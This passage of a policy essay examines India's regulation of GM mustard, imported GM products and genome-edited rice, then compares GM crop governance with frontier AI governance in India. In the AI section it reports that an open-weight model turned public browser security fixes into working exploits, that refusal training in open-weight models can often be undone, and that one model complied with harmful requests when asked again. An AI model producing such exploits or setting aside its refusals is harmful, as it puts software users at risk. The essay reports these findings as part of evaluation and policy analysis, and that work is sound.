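The split sent the case to Justices Abhay Oka, Sudhanshu Dhulia and Ujjal Bhuyan. In March 2025 they scheduled the hearing for 15 and 16 April and planned to sit until they had finished, because the case had so many files (DY365, *Supreme Court Sets April Hearing for Petitions Challenging GM Mustard Approval*, 2025). No final ruling followed, and Oka and Dhulia retired later that year, so the court needs a new bench.

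In February 2026, The Economic Times reported in *Government panel said to review future of key GM food crop* that a panel of ministers would discuss field trials of the mustard and try to agree on a policy. The report relied on one unnamed person, who thought a decision could strengthen the government's position when the court returned to the case. The article appeared just after a trade deal with the United States that lowered duties on farm goods, including some from GM crops, and farmers' groups were protesting against the deal.

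The government was still giving mixed signals that summer. In July the agriculture minister spoke in favour of non-GM oilseed research. The same month ICAR, part of his ministry, helped organise a meeting that called for time-bound approvals of GM crops, according to Prokerala's *Roundtable calls for science-based steps to expedite safe adoption* (2026). In early December *India a complex market for GM crops with Govt indecisive, say analysts* still described the government as undecided. The court had not ruled, and there was no sign of a finished national policy.

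### What court supervision added and what it cost

The court's main achievement was disclosure. Its orders helped put the safety data for Bt cotton and Bt brinjal online, which let outside scientists find real faults. The court also required isolation distances and a named scientist for each trial, and it appointed the TEC, whose members found problems that GEAC had missed.

These gains did not become routine. Nagarathna found that GEAC had not published the mustard's safety dossier on its website, about 15 years after the court had obtained the dossiers for cotton and brinjal. The ministry said the public could review the whole mustard dossier in 2016, but a dossier that people can inspect for a limited time is much less useful than one anyone can download. A standing rule to publish every dossier would have done more than separate orders about particular crops.

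The judges did make the government give reasons. Before 2024, nobody outside GEAC could easily see that the committee had asked for bee studies, postponed them and then done without them. The two opinions set this out in public, so readers can decide which judge was right. But the government gave these reasons after the approval. If GEAC had known it would have to publish its reasons, it might have had the studies done or defended its decision to skip them.

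The main harm is years of uncertainty. Policy Circle's *GM mustard delay has deepened India’s edible oil shortage* estimates that the delay since 2017 may have cost India up to 309 billion rupees, or about $3.5 billion, in lost output, extra imports and missed farm income. The estimate is probably too high because it assumes yield gains of 25–30%, and farmers who already grow good hybrids would gain less. Even at face value, it comes to roughly $400 million a year, while India spends more than $17 billion a year on imported vegetable oil, according to The Economic Times.

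The court is responsible for only part of the delay. The ministry and GEAC held up the mustard for more than five years before the judges stopped it, and seed companies would also have needed time to multiply the seed and get commercial clearance. The judges are responsible for the delay since November 2022, which covers five sowing seasons.

Their order also stopped the planting that could have supplied missing evidence. The two bee studies needed at most ten acres and perhaps two winters. The court could have allowed those plots under supervision while barring sale and keeping the crop out of farmers' fields. It had allowed DMH-11 in named fields in 2006. By the 2024 ruling, the judges might have had Indian data on the pollinators they disagreed about.

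## Deciding what the rules cover: imports and genome-edited crops

Indian farmers are not allowed to grow GM soybeans, but many Indians cook with oil made from them. The 1989 Rules cover GM products as well as GM plants, so officials have had to decide what to exempt, both among imported food and feed and among genome-edited crops. How precautionary a government is depends partly on such decisions. For both imports and genome-edited crops, people have argued about what counts as GM as well as what is safe.

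### GM oil, feed and grain

Oil from certain GM soybeans and canola is almost the only GM farm product India lets in, according to a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) report summarised by OFI Magazine, a trade journal on oils and fats. India imported 4.15 million tonnes of soybean oil in 2024, including 2.34 million from Argentina and 0.74 million from Brazil, two of the largest growers of GM crops. BW Retail World's *India Soybean Oil Imports Seen Surging In OY25* forecasts imports of 4.7–4.9 million tonnes for 2025–26, or about 30% of India's edible oil imports.

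Refined oil can't sprout, so it can't spread a gene in Indian fields, and like mustard oil it contains almost no protein. The exemption therefore makes sense, though it leaves Indian oilseed growers competing with farmers abroad who use seed that Indian growers are not allowed to plant.

Soybean meal, the cake left after pressing, is a harder case because it is mostly fed to animals for its protein. In August 2021, after a price spike hurt poultry farmers, the government allowed imports of 1.2 million tonnes of GM meal as one-time relief, and later extended the permit to September 2022. The Ministry of Commerce & Industry explained that the environment ministry had no objection because crushed beans contain no living modified organism. The Coalition for a GM-Free India replied that GEAC was abdicating its responsibility (Ghai, 2021, *Regulation of GM food subject to life inside it*). Checking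 for living organisms is a good test for gene flow, since meal can't cross with anything, but it doesn't settle whether the meal is safe to eat, which another body has to decide.

It has been unclear which body has that job. The environment ministry's 2007 exemption for processed food should have given it to the Food Safety and Standards Authority of India (FSSAI). But FSSAI had not yet written its rules, so the ministry suspended the exemption and GEAC kept the task. *Operationalizing the Regulation of Genetically Modified Foods in India*, an FSSAI document, proposed that FSSAI assess the safety of all GM food and approve processed food, while GEAC would approve anything living, such as grain. In November 2022 FSSAI published draft rules that would require its approval before anyone sold GM food. Three years later, according to USDA, it was still working on them. Applications to import soybean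 meal, processed food and distillers' grains (the residue left after making ethanol from maize) had stalled, partly because of confusion over which body was responsible.

These products therefore stay out even though no regulator has found them dangerous. An importer can appeal a GEAC refusal but has no decision to appeal if GEAC never answers.

### Pressure from the US trade talks

American farmers want to sell India maize and soybeans, and 94% of American maize is GM, according to S&P Global. Outlook Business' *India Firm on Denying US GM Food Imports Under Trade Deal* reported in 2025 that India was unlikely to accept either crop but might make an exception for animal feed. SpicyIP's *Keeping Up with The (GM) Crops* (2025) explains that one reason for keeping GM feed out is to protect exports to places with strict rules, such as the European Union. The EU's own imports weaken that reason,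 because it is one of the largest importers of GM soya and maize for feed. Indian cattle already eat cake from home-grown cottonseed, nearly all of it GM (Bt).

India and the United States announced a framework for a trade agreement in February 2026. According to the Ministry of Commerce & Industry's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), India would cut or abolish tariffs on soybean oil, red sorghum and distillers' grains. It also agreed to address "long-standing non-tariff barriers" to American food and farm products, which could easily include GM rules. An official told PTI that the lower duty would apply to only 500,000 tonnes of distillers' grains, about 1% of the animal feed India uses each year (Rediff's *India Grants Duty Concession on US DDGS*). Producing that much would take about 1.6 million tonnes of maize at S&P Global's conversion rate.

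The commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said the pact had no provision for importing GM farm products. The government argued that processing removes the traces of genetic modification, according to Poultry India's *Nod for Animal Feed Import Triggers Unease Among Farmer Outfits* (2026). This argument is stronger for refined oil than for distillers' grains, because fermentation uses up the starch but leaves most of the protein.

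Goyal went further on 3 November and told students that India had never allowed GM products in and never would (The New Indian Express' *India has never allowed import of GM products* (2026)). This is true only if "GM product" means something that can grow, given the imports of soybean oil and the 2021 meal. The trade deal was still a proposal in mid-November. Meanwhile, the American grain industry was promoting its maize to India as a raw material for ethanol, and arguing that officials should judge it by its carbon emissions rather than simply as GM grain (Hindustan Times' *US pitches maize for India’s E85, SAF ethanol push* (2026)).

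The GM rules protect farmers from competition as well as from risk. India charges 15% duty on the first 500,000 tonnes of imported maize and 50% on the rest, and American maize costs about 70% of the Indian price before shipping. If a trade deal lowered the duty, the ban on GM grain would still keep out most American maize. Livestock farmers pay for this protection through higher feed prices. In 2025–26 Indian soybean meal cost almost 60% more than American meal, though a poor harvest explains part of the difference. A government may have good reasons to shelter small farmers, and a tariff does this openly and can be negotiated. Using a safety rule for the same purpose makes it harder to trust the regulator on safety.

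### What the 2022 exemption removed and kept

SDN-1 and SDN-2 edits both make small changes to a plant's own DNA, but only SDN-2 uses a template for the cell to copy. SDN-3 edits insert a longer stretch of DNA, which can be a whole gene from another species, at a chosen site.

In 2022 the environment ministry issued a memorandum that exempted SDN-1 and SDN-2 plants from parts of the 1989 Rules, provided that no foreign DNA remained. SDN-3 plants stayed under GEAC, like other GM crops. Exempt plants no longer needed GEAC's environmental and food safety assessments or its final decision. FSSAI also left them out of its draft rules on GM food.

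Developers still have to follow DBT's 2022 guidelines on edited plants and its review procedures for the two exempt classes. The foreign DNA must also be confirmed gone, mainly by the biosafety committee of the developer's own institution. New varieties then go through the same national yield trials as conventionally bred ones.

Supporters of the exemption usually argue that regulators should judge the plant rather than the method used to produce it. Breeders have long used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations, which change far more of the genome than a single edit does, and most countries let farmers grow the resulting plants without a GM review. It seems arbitrary to require years of tests for an edited plant and none for these. Public institutes also gain most from cheaper approval, since they have the least money for tests.

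The argument supports a different rule from the one India adopted. Canada reviews any plant whose new trait falls at least 20–30% outside the range of ordinary varieties, whether breeders produced it by crossing, editing or inserting a gene (Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops*). India instead exempts plants according to how scientists changed the DNA. The difference matters most for herbicide tolerance, the trait at the centre of the dispute over DMH-11, because a small edit to one of a plant's own enzymes can let it survive some weedkillers. Such a crop could skip GEAC review, even though farmers might spray it just as they would a GM one.

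A small change in DNA can also have a large effect, such as raising the level of a natural toxin, and editing can make unintended cuts elsewhere in the genome. Both are reasons to check the finished plant, though they also apply to plants bred with radiation. The larger weakness is that the developer's own institution does much of the checking.

Other governments differ on whether genome-edited crops count as GM. New Zealand and South Africa treat them as GM. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to exempt plants with up to 20 small changes, but to require labels on the seed. An Indian exporter could therefore sell a rice that India treats as ordinary but the importing country treats as GM, and customs laboratories would have no inserted gene to test for.

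### The two edited rices and their trial data

In May 2025, the agriculture minister announced two rice varieties from ICAR institutes, Pusa DST Rice 1 and DRR Dhan 100, also called Kamala. Pusa DST Rice 1 is a version of MTU1010, a popular southern variety, meant to tolerate salty and alkaline soil. To make Kamala, scientists started with the variety Samba Mahsuri and edited a gene involved in breaking down cytokinin, a growth hormone, so that the plant would produce more grain. Shaastra reported that Kamala yields 20–25% more, matures 20 days sooner and tolerates drought better.

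ICAR tested both edited rices in a national programme that sends more than 1,200 coded entries a year to research stations, whose staff don't know which variety they are growing. Each edited rice grew alongside its parent for two years. To pass, it had to match the parent overall and beat it on the improved trait. ICAR judged this in the region where the parent is officially released, which was the south for both rices. PIB, the government's press office, published the results below as part of ICAR's reply to its critics.

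| Rice and conditions | Sites counted | Edited rice (kg/ha) | Parent (kg/ha) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusa DST Rice 1, alkaline soil, 2024 | 5 | 3,731 | 3,254 | 15% |
| Pusa DST Rice 1, inland salty soil, 2024 | 1 | 3,508 | 3,199 | 10% |
| Pusa DST Rice 1, coastal salty soil, 2024 | 2 | 2,493 | 1,912 | 30% |
| Kamala, monsoon 2023 | 7 | 5,270 | 4,829 | 9% |
| Kamala, winter 2023–24 | 8 | 5,243 | 4,299 | 22% |
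| Kamala, monsoon 2024 | 6 | 4,961 | 4,494 | 10% |

After reading the programme's annual reports, the Coalition for a GM-Free India accused ICAR and the agriculture ministry of "scientific fraud" on 30 October 2025 (Rediff's *ICAR Rice Data 'Rigged' Claimed*). It pointed out that Pusa DST Rice 1 had yielded less than its parent at 12 of 20 sites in 2023, and that Kamala had done so at 8 of 19. It also said that ICAR had based its conclusions about salty and alkaline soil on a few southern sites and ignored the rest.

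ICAR denied every charge. It mainly argued that the Coalition had averaged results from across the country, although both rice varieties were meant for the south. It also said it had dropped sites where the trial was badly run or the soil was not salty enough to test the trait.

ICAR has the better case on Pusa DST Rice 1 in ordinary soil, where it expected the rice only to equal its parent. If the two performed the same, Pusa DST Rice 1 would still lose at least 12 of 20 comparisons by chance about a quarter of the time. Judging a variety where farmers will grow it is also reasonable, and ICAR adopted that rule in 2017, long before these trials.

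The evidence on salty soil is thin, though. The inland result comes from one site in one season. ICAR dropped another site, Vytilla, from the inland trial because heavy rain had reduced the salt stress, but counted it in the coastal trial the same season.

For Kamala, the question is how ICAR chose the sites. It grew the rice at 23 sites in the 2023 monsoon but counted only 14, and at those 14 Kamala yielded at least as much as its parent. If the Coalition counted correctly, nearly all the sites where Kamala yielded less than its parent were among those ICAR left out. This could be innocent, since bad trials can produce bad results. But ICAR says it chose sites partly by "statistical significance". That method is sound if it means ICAR discarded trials in which yields varied erratically from plot to plot, but if it means ICAR discarded sites where the two rices didn't differ significantly,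 the average gain will be too high.

ICAR was also inconsistent about geography. It told the Coalition to ignore sites outside the south, but cited a 47% gain at two sites in central India in Kamala's favour. Even its southern figures are lower than what Shaastra reported. Weighted by the number of sites, they show a gain of about 14%, and the crop flowered 5 to 12 days earlier on average, not the 20 Shaastra reported.

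This evidence falls short of showing fraud and better fits an institution that was too generous to its own product. ICAR bred the rice, ran the trials and decided which sites counted. Coding the entries guards against bias among field staff, but not against choices made after the harvest. An outside statistician could settle most of the dispute by reanalysing the published data with exclusion rules fixed in advance. ICAR deserves credit for publishing that data, since the Coalition could not have made its case without it. ICAR tightened its publication rules after the dispute, according to The Wire's *ICAR Tightens Publication Rules After Dispute Over Genome-Edited Rice Data*, which would be a loss if less data came out as a result.

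### Who owns the editing tools

Foreign institutions and companies hold the main patents on CRISPR, so ICAR needs a licence before it can sell the rice. According to Down To Earth's *Is India’s CRISPR feat with rice a costly proposition?*, ICAR at first dismissed the problem. Its director general, M.L. Jat, later said that the government would buy a licence and that a committee was negotiating. The USDA Foreign Agricultural Service's *GAIN Reports from December 15, 2025* (2025) still described the rice as waiting for licensing agreements. Kaveri, a large Indian seed company, has licensed the editing platform of the American company Pairwise for maize, cotton, rice, mustard and other crops.

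Farmers may never notice these patents if the government pays a modest one-time fee. If the fee is instead a royalty on every packet of seed, India could repeat its dispute with Monsanto over cotton, this time over a crop that far more people grow and eat.

The University of Delhi, which developed the GM mustard DMH-11, has also produced a genome-edited mustard, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *ICAR Launches World's First Genome-Edited Rice*, an exam-coaching page. Its release was expected in 2026, but there was no sign of it by early December. If the edited mustard qualifies for the exemption, farmers could be growing it before the Supreme Court decides on DMH-11.

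### GM maize in Punjab

Crops with inserted genes still go through the old system. In June 2025 GEAC allowed Punjab Agricultural University to run trials of GM maize for Bayer. One trial was to test how well glyphosate controlled weeds around herbicide-tolerant maize, and another was to test how well insect-resistant maize withstood caterpillars. GEAC had asked 11 states for consent, and only Punjab agreed.

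The Coalition asked Punjab to withdraw its consent, pointing out that the state had banned glyphosate in 2018. A trial can still be useful where farmers are not allowed to use the product, because the results may apply elsewhere. But Punjab would have to lift its ban before its farmers could benefit. SpicyIP criticised GEAC for going ahead without a specific protocol for assessing HT crops and without publishing the biosafety dossier. GEAC said the trials were only for research and that the central government would decide on any commercial use. There is no sign of published results.

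### The July 2026 roundtable

On 25 July 2026 ICAR, the seed industry's federation and the Trust for Advancement of Agricultural Sciences (TAAS) brought 80 to 90 people together in Delhi to discuss reform. Rajendra Singh Paroda, whose appointment to the TEC the petitioners had opposed, co-chaired the meeting with the founder of a seed company. C.D. Mayee, the former GEAC co-chair, gave a keynote speech. TAAS's *Roundtable Calls for Science-Based Reforms* (2026) lists four demands:

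- Approvals within fixed times, with checks in proportion to the risk.
- Less repeat testing, using safety data from other countries.
- Clear boundaries for SDN-1 and SDN-2 plants.
- Better coordination between the ministries, FSSAI and the states.

Fixed deadlines and clear limits on what the rules cover would help critics as well as developers, because both need to know who decides and when. Argentina already lets developers ask at an early stage whether the regulator will treat a plant as GM. The demand for foreign data would revive the disagreement between Justices Karol and Nagarathna over the bee studies, unless GEAC said which findings apply to Indian conditions. None of the speakers TAAS names came from a campaign group, so the consensus it reports is among people who mostly agreed beforehand. The organisers planned to send ministries a policy paper, but the government was still undecided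 in early December.

### Did the exemption avoid the old conflict?

The exemption has worked for developers so far. ICAR announced the rices three years after the memorandum, and no court has stopped them. DMH-11, by contrast, went into first-level trials in 2010, and farmers still can't plant it.

But much of the conflict has moved, and the coalition that fought Bt brinjal now accuses ICAR instead of GEAC. The coalition called the release of the rice illegal and demanded its withdrawal on health, environmental and legal grounds, according to Counterview's *Illegal release of gene-edited rice triggers backlash from civil society groups* (2025). The most detailed public fight has been about yields, perhaps because the yield data are public and there is no GEAC safety dossier like those campaigners fought to see for cotton and brinjal.

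The exemption is also legally fragile, because the 1989 Rules cover edited plants and only a ministry memorandum exempts them. A later minister could withdraw the memorandum, or a court could strike it down. Opponents can challenge it through public interest litigation, as they challenged GEAC's approvals. If they won, the ruling would affect every exempt crop, including any that farmers were already growing.

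The government could make the exemption sturdier without going back to full review. It could write the exemption into the 1989 Rules after public consultation, and require developers to register each edited plant and publish the DNA change and the test for leftover foreign genes. It could also require GEAC review of certain traits, however breeders produced them, starting with herbicide tolerance and new toxins. A salt-tolerant rice would then go straight to yield trials, while GEAC would ask the same questions about an edited herbicide-tolerant mustard as it did about DMH-11.

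## Where frontier AI resembles GM crops and where it does not

A developing country deciding about frontier AI faces much of what India faced with GM crops: a few foreign companies, large promised gains, disputed risks and few experts to judge them. But India could keep Bt brinjal out of most fields by refusing to approve it, while a similar refusal would do much less to keep out AI software.

### Earlier comparisons and their critics

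The abstract of Grotto's *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* could describe either GM crops or AI. It presents a technology that American public money and mostly American companies produced, that most scientists and officials think is safe, and that some commentators warn could cause a planet-wide catastrophe if used carelessly or maliciously. This is the view from the country that developed the technology. India had to judge a gene that an American company owned, so lessons for the United States may not suit India.

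Supporters of a pause in AI development have studied Europe's anti-GM campaigns because they helped to stop new approvals in the late 1990s, although no GM crop had caused a disaster. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had made people uneasy, supermarkets dropped GM ingredients, and Green parties sat in several governments. Supporters of a pause concede that AI protesters have fewer allies in power. Sceptics add that governments see AI as a matter of national competition, which GM food never was.

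India's record also gives reason to doubt that campaigners could stop frontier AI. Campaigners in India stopped Bt brinjal, a genetically modified eggplant, before anyone was eating it, but they could not stop Bt cotton once farmers in Gujarat had seen it survive the bollworm. People who already use AI every day are more like those farmers, because they have seen what it can do.

A more general objection is that anyone can choose the comparison that suits their conclusion, such as nuclear weapons to argue for strict control or the internet to argue for leaving companies alone. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that take lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Critics often attack such comparisons because the technologies differ, but Hatz thinks the comparisons are still useful for supplying concepts, warning of approaches that failed and widening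 the range of policies people will consider.

Drawing on several historical cases makes it harder to choose only one that suits the argument. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024), an essay from George Washington University, covers biotechnology, commercial flight and the internet. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses historical cases together with modelling, simulations and adversarial testing. With a single case such as India's regulation of GM crops, the safest approach is to ask what caused each result and whether the same cause is present in AI.

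### Seven points of comparison

| Question | GM crops in India | Frontier AI | Effect on the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who develops it, and where? | Monsanto and its Indian partner, then Indian public institutes as well | Mostly American and Chinese companies | Strengthens it |
| Can a state keep it out? | Partly, because seed needs land and a season | Hardly, if people can download it | Weakens it |
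| What can the regulator inspect? | The developer's dossier, the plant and the field | What the developer discloses, or the whole model if its weights are open | Strengthens it for closed models |
| Does harm stay local? | Mostly, though pests cross borders | Often not | Weakens it |
| Can release be undone? | Not once the gene has spread | Yes for closed models, no for open-weight ones | Strengthens it for open-weight models |
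| How fast are products replaced? | Over decades | Within months | Weakens it |
| Who gains? | Growers and seed companies, and shoppers much less | Users in many occupations, and the developers | Strengthens the case for counting the cost of refusal |

Several comparisons between frontier AI and GM crops depend on whether the AI model is closed or open-weight. A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, and customers use it over the internet. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers.

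### Borders and harm from abroad

Banned cotton has to grow outdoors for months, where an inspector can test a leaf, whereas using a banned AI model takes only an internet connection. A government can ask the developer of a closed model to refuse local customers, or order internet providers to block the site. Users can often get round both measures with a virtual private network, which makes their connection appear to come from another country.

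Open-weight models are even harder to keep out, though their size limits who can run them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has three trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory, almost 50 times what a good laptop has. A company with enough servers can still run such a model in any country. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that demand for the previous version, K3, overwhelmed Moonshot's computers within three days, and that releasing the weights would let other organisations host it. Data centres are the closest AI equivalent to a visible field of GM crops, but a government can only inspect those on its own territory.

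GM crops and frontier AI also start from opposite defaults. IRGC (2018), a Swiss-based body that studies how governments handle risk, notes that people generally expect regulation in the life sciences, unlike in information technology. India's 1989 Rules forbid release unless GEAC allows it, so farmers can't legally plant a GM crop until it does, whereas people go on using an AI model unless a regulator intervenes.

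Refusing approval also protects a country less from AI than from GM crops. Brinjal pollen does not travel far, so a country that keeps the crop out avoids most of the harm it might do, but software attacks can come from anywhere. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker abroad could use such attacks against Firefox users in India whether or not India had approved the model.

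This can make waiting worse than immediate release. In the earlier invented example, waiting three years for a perfect test was worth 1,530, against 1,000 for immediate release. Now suppose that three-quarters of the possible harm of 10,000 would reach the country even if its government refused the product. The government's decision then affects only 2,500 of the harm, which still has a 10% chance of occurring, so immediate release is worth 2,000 − 250 = 1,750 compared with refusing. Waiting is still worth 1,530, so release is now better, and a perfect test would be worth waiting for only if it took less than about seven months.

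None of this applies to harm that stays where the model is used. If a hospital or welfare office relies on a model that makes mistakes, its own patients or claimants suffer. Testing the model before it is adopted protects them much as a field trial protects farmers.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A government could concentrate on the few companies that run closed models if open-weight models were years behind, but the best ones are only months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

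The gap between open-weight and closed models seems to be wider in cybersecurity, where the danger is easiest to see. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a gap of four to seven months that summer, using GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025.

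These figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which may explain the difference. Raschka points out that companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

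Even a gap of ten months is short by the standards of Indian regulation. By the time India approved Bt cotton in 2002, American farmers had been growing it widely for at least four years. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, came out on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had the same score on the index, 64 days later. A regulator that began a six-month review of the Claude model on its release day would finish in March 2027, about four months after anyone could download a model with the same score. Anthropic has since replaced the Claude model.

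India's legal cotton growers still depend on genes approved in 2002 and 2006. A safety finding about one of these genes, such as Cry1Ac, stays useful for as long as farmers plant cotton containing it, while a finding about one AI model is of little use for judging its successor. AISI warned that its own tests could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the latest jumps in closed ones.

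The lag does give people time to prepare. While a dangerous ability exists only in closed models, their developers can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw a model, and defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses. Developers lose that control when an equally capable model becomes downloadable. Users can often undo the training that makes an open-weight model refuse harmful requests. AISI's testers didn't need to do this with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which refused only occasionally and complied when they asked again.

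An open-weight model resembles a gene that has escaped into wild plants, except that people have to choose to copy the model, while the gene spreads on its own. Most people will switch when a better model appears, but the old one could still do harm if the few who keep it are criminals.

The permanence of an open-weight release is also valuable to users. An organisation can run the model privately, adapt it and pay only for the computing, and no provider can change it or take it away. Indian critics of Monsanto wanted public seed to provide much the same independence. With AI, a government can't have that independence and also keep the power to recall the model.

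### Where the comparison is strong

Every model Raschka names comes from an American or Chinese company. India was better placed with crops, because the University of Delhi could develop a GM mustard and ICAR could edit rice. Building a model with three trillion parameters is a much larger undertaking for a public institute, so the early choices about AI are made outside India. In IRGC's account of GM crops, companies competed for position before they knew what the benefits would be, and the initiative passed to the most powerful group with the strongest incentive. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early decisions about AI's design and governance can shape policy for a long time.

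AI developers also hold most of the safety evidence, as Mahyco did. Bommasani and colleagues describe "systemic opacity" in the AI industry, including about the data companies use, their safety practices and the tests they run before release. The problem is worse for a country where the developer is not based. Greenpeace could demand the brinjal data only because Mahyco had given it to a government department. If a foreign AI company never files anything in India, citizens have no record to request.

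Scarce expertise matters at least as much. A Bt gene makes one known protein for one purpose, and a laboratory can test for it. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that generative AI is a poor target for regulation because it is general and adaptable, and that good evaluations are hard to design. Running a test can be cheap. In one of AISI's tests, a model tries to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten attempts cost less than $1,000. It is harder to find people who can build such a network and interpret the results. GEAC's secretariat had a single research officer and could not have done that work.

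Finally, a poor country has a lot to lose by refusing the technology. Bommasani and colleagues expect AI to bring gains in fields such as agriculture, medicine and education, though they were advising the state where many of the leading companies are based. The gains from AI are harder to verify than those from a seed. The randomised trial in Bangladesh could compare two brinjals that differed by one gene. A model that helps a programmer may do nothing for a farmer, so each important use of AI needs its own trial.

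### Which Indian findings carry over

| Finding from India | For frontier AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders with access to the data find faults that the regulator missed | Carries over | Developers hold the evidence in both cases |
| People distrust experts who gain from the answer | Carries over | Many AI specialists work for developers or depend on their money |
| A halt with no study, deadline or budget teaches nothing | Carries over | Evidence appears only if somebody has the job of producing it |
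| Rules based on how a product was made miss others with the same effects | Carries over | Thresholds based on computing power have the same weakness |
| Conditions fail when millions of users must follow them unsupervised | With changes | The developer of a closed model can enforce them; nobody can for an open-weight one |
| Publishing the dossier improves scrutiny | With changes | The state must first get the developer to file one |
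| Waiting for a good test can be worth the cost | With changes | Tests must be short, and waiting helps mainly against harm from local use |
| Warning signs help only if somebody has to act on them | With changes | The signs will often come from abroad |
| Public meetings draw out objections that experts overlook | With changes | People need to discuss particular uses, since a model has no single purpose |
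| Isolation distances and certified plots contain a trial | Does not carry over | A model has no field |
| A state government can block a trial by refusing consent | Does not carry over | Testers can work anywhere |
| Refusing approval keeps most of the product out | Does not carry over | People can reach or download it from abroad |

The finding about how a product was made applies to AI because AI rules often cover models based on how much computing was used to train them. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and want governments to be able to replace computing with another measure as well as update the threshold. A fixed threshold would miss a dangerous model trained with less computing, just as India's exemption could miss a gene-edited herbicide-tolerant crop.

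The comparison holds only partly for court orders. The Supreme Court could stop GM mustard because one Indian university held the approval and obeyed. It has no similar control over a foreign company with no office in India, or over a model file that thousands of people have already copied. It could still order an Indian ministry to stop using a model until someone had tested it.

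## Governing frontier AI from outside the US and EU

India has no law written specifically for AI. As late as December 2025 the government told Parliament that India did not need one. The government changed its position in October 2026, but by early December it had not published the consultation paper that was supposed to start the process.

### India's guidelines and the planned law

The main official text is *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a committee that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) appointed in July 2025. One of its seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when other things are equal. This is nearly the reverse of the rule that the Supreme Court applied to polluting factories in 1996, under which doubt counts against the developer. But other things are seldom equal, and the guidelines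 are not binding. The court made precaution part of environmental law, but it is unclear whether judges would apply it to software.

The committee wanted to govern the uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Existing regulators would oversee AI in their own sectors, so the Reserve Bank of India would oversee its use in banking. The committee thought that current statutes already cover many of the harms, such as deepfakes that impersonate people, but it also found gaps. For instance, software that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus, so the committee wanted the law against sex selection reviewed. Developers would begin with voluntary commitments, some of which regulators could later make compulsory.

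On 8 October 2026 India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. He called safety its most important point and said industry would have to take primary responsibility for managing the risks, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later he said the risks now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that he did not explain what prompted the change.

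The ministry had still not released the consultation paper by 6 December, citing developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). This is a weak reason to hold back a paper whose purpose is to ask questions. New models come out every few months, so a ministry that waits for the technology to settle can wait indefinitely. The delay would make more sense if officials were rewriting the paper to address a particular new risk, and it did come at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption.

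Sector bodies have issued AI guidelines without a law. On 30 October the telecom regulator released draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecom systems (Rai, 2026, *TRAI & AI*). In November CERT-In, the government's cyber emergency team, issued guidelines for AI security audits with four tiers of risk and no relaxed standards for small firms. But the document does not state its legal basis, its start date or the consequences of ignoring it (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework*).

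### The safety institute, the summit and the courts

India's government was slow to decide whether it wanted a body like Britain's AI Security Institute. *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024) reports that supporters wanted India to have a say in global standards and to gain testing skills that the government lacked. Sceptics in industry and government feared another layer of bureaucracy, and some suspected that India was only copying the West. Chaudhuri suggested an institute that stayed away from regulation, which is roughly what the government created. The IndiaAI Safety Institute does research, drafts standards and tests systems, while sector regulators still handle enforcement.

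In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, and 88 countries signed its declaration. In *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI*, the journalist Saumya Kalia interviewed Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami of IT for Change, an Indian non-profit. Kalia observed that grassroots organisations and unions had taken no part in the summit's discussions of data sovereignty. Gurumurthy and Chami agreed that the range of voices was too narrow, though they thought a large spectacle was rarely the right place for serious public debate.

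The best-known AI cases in Indian courts are about specific harms. The lawyer Chaitanya Rohilla and the journalist Rajat Sharma filed public interest petitions about deepfakes in the Delhi High Court, and in November 2024 the court told the government to name the members of a committee on the subject. The same month, the news agency ANI sued OpenAI there for using its articles to train models. Neither dispute is about whether a frontier model is safe to release. As in the GM cases, though, the judges hearing the deepfake petitions responded to a technical question by asking for a committee.

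### Laws without the staff to enforce them

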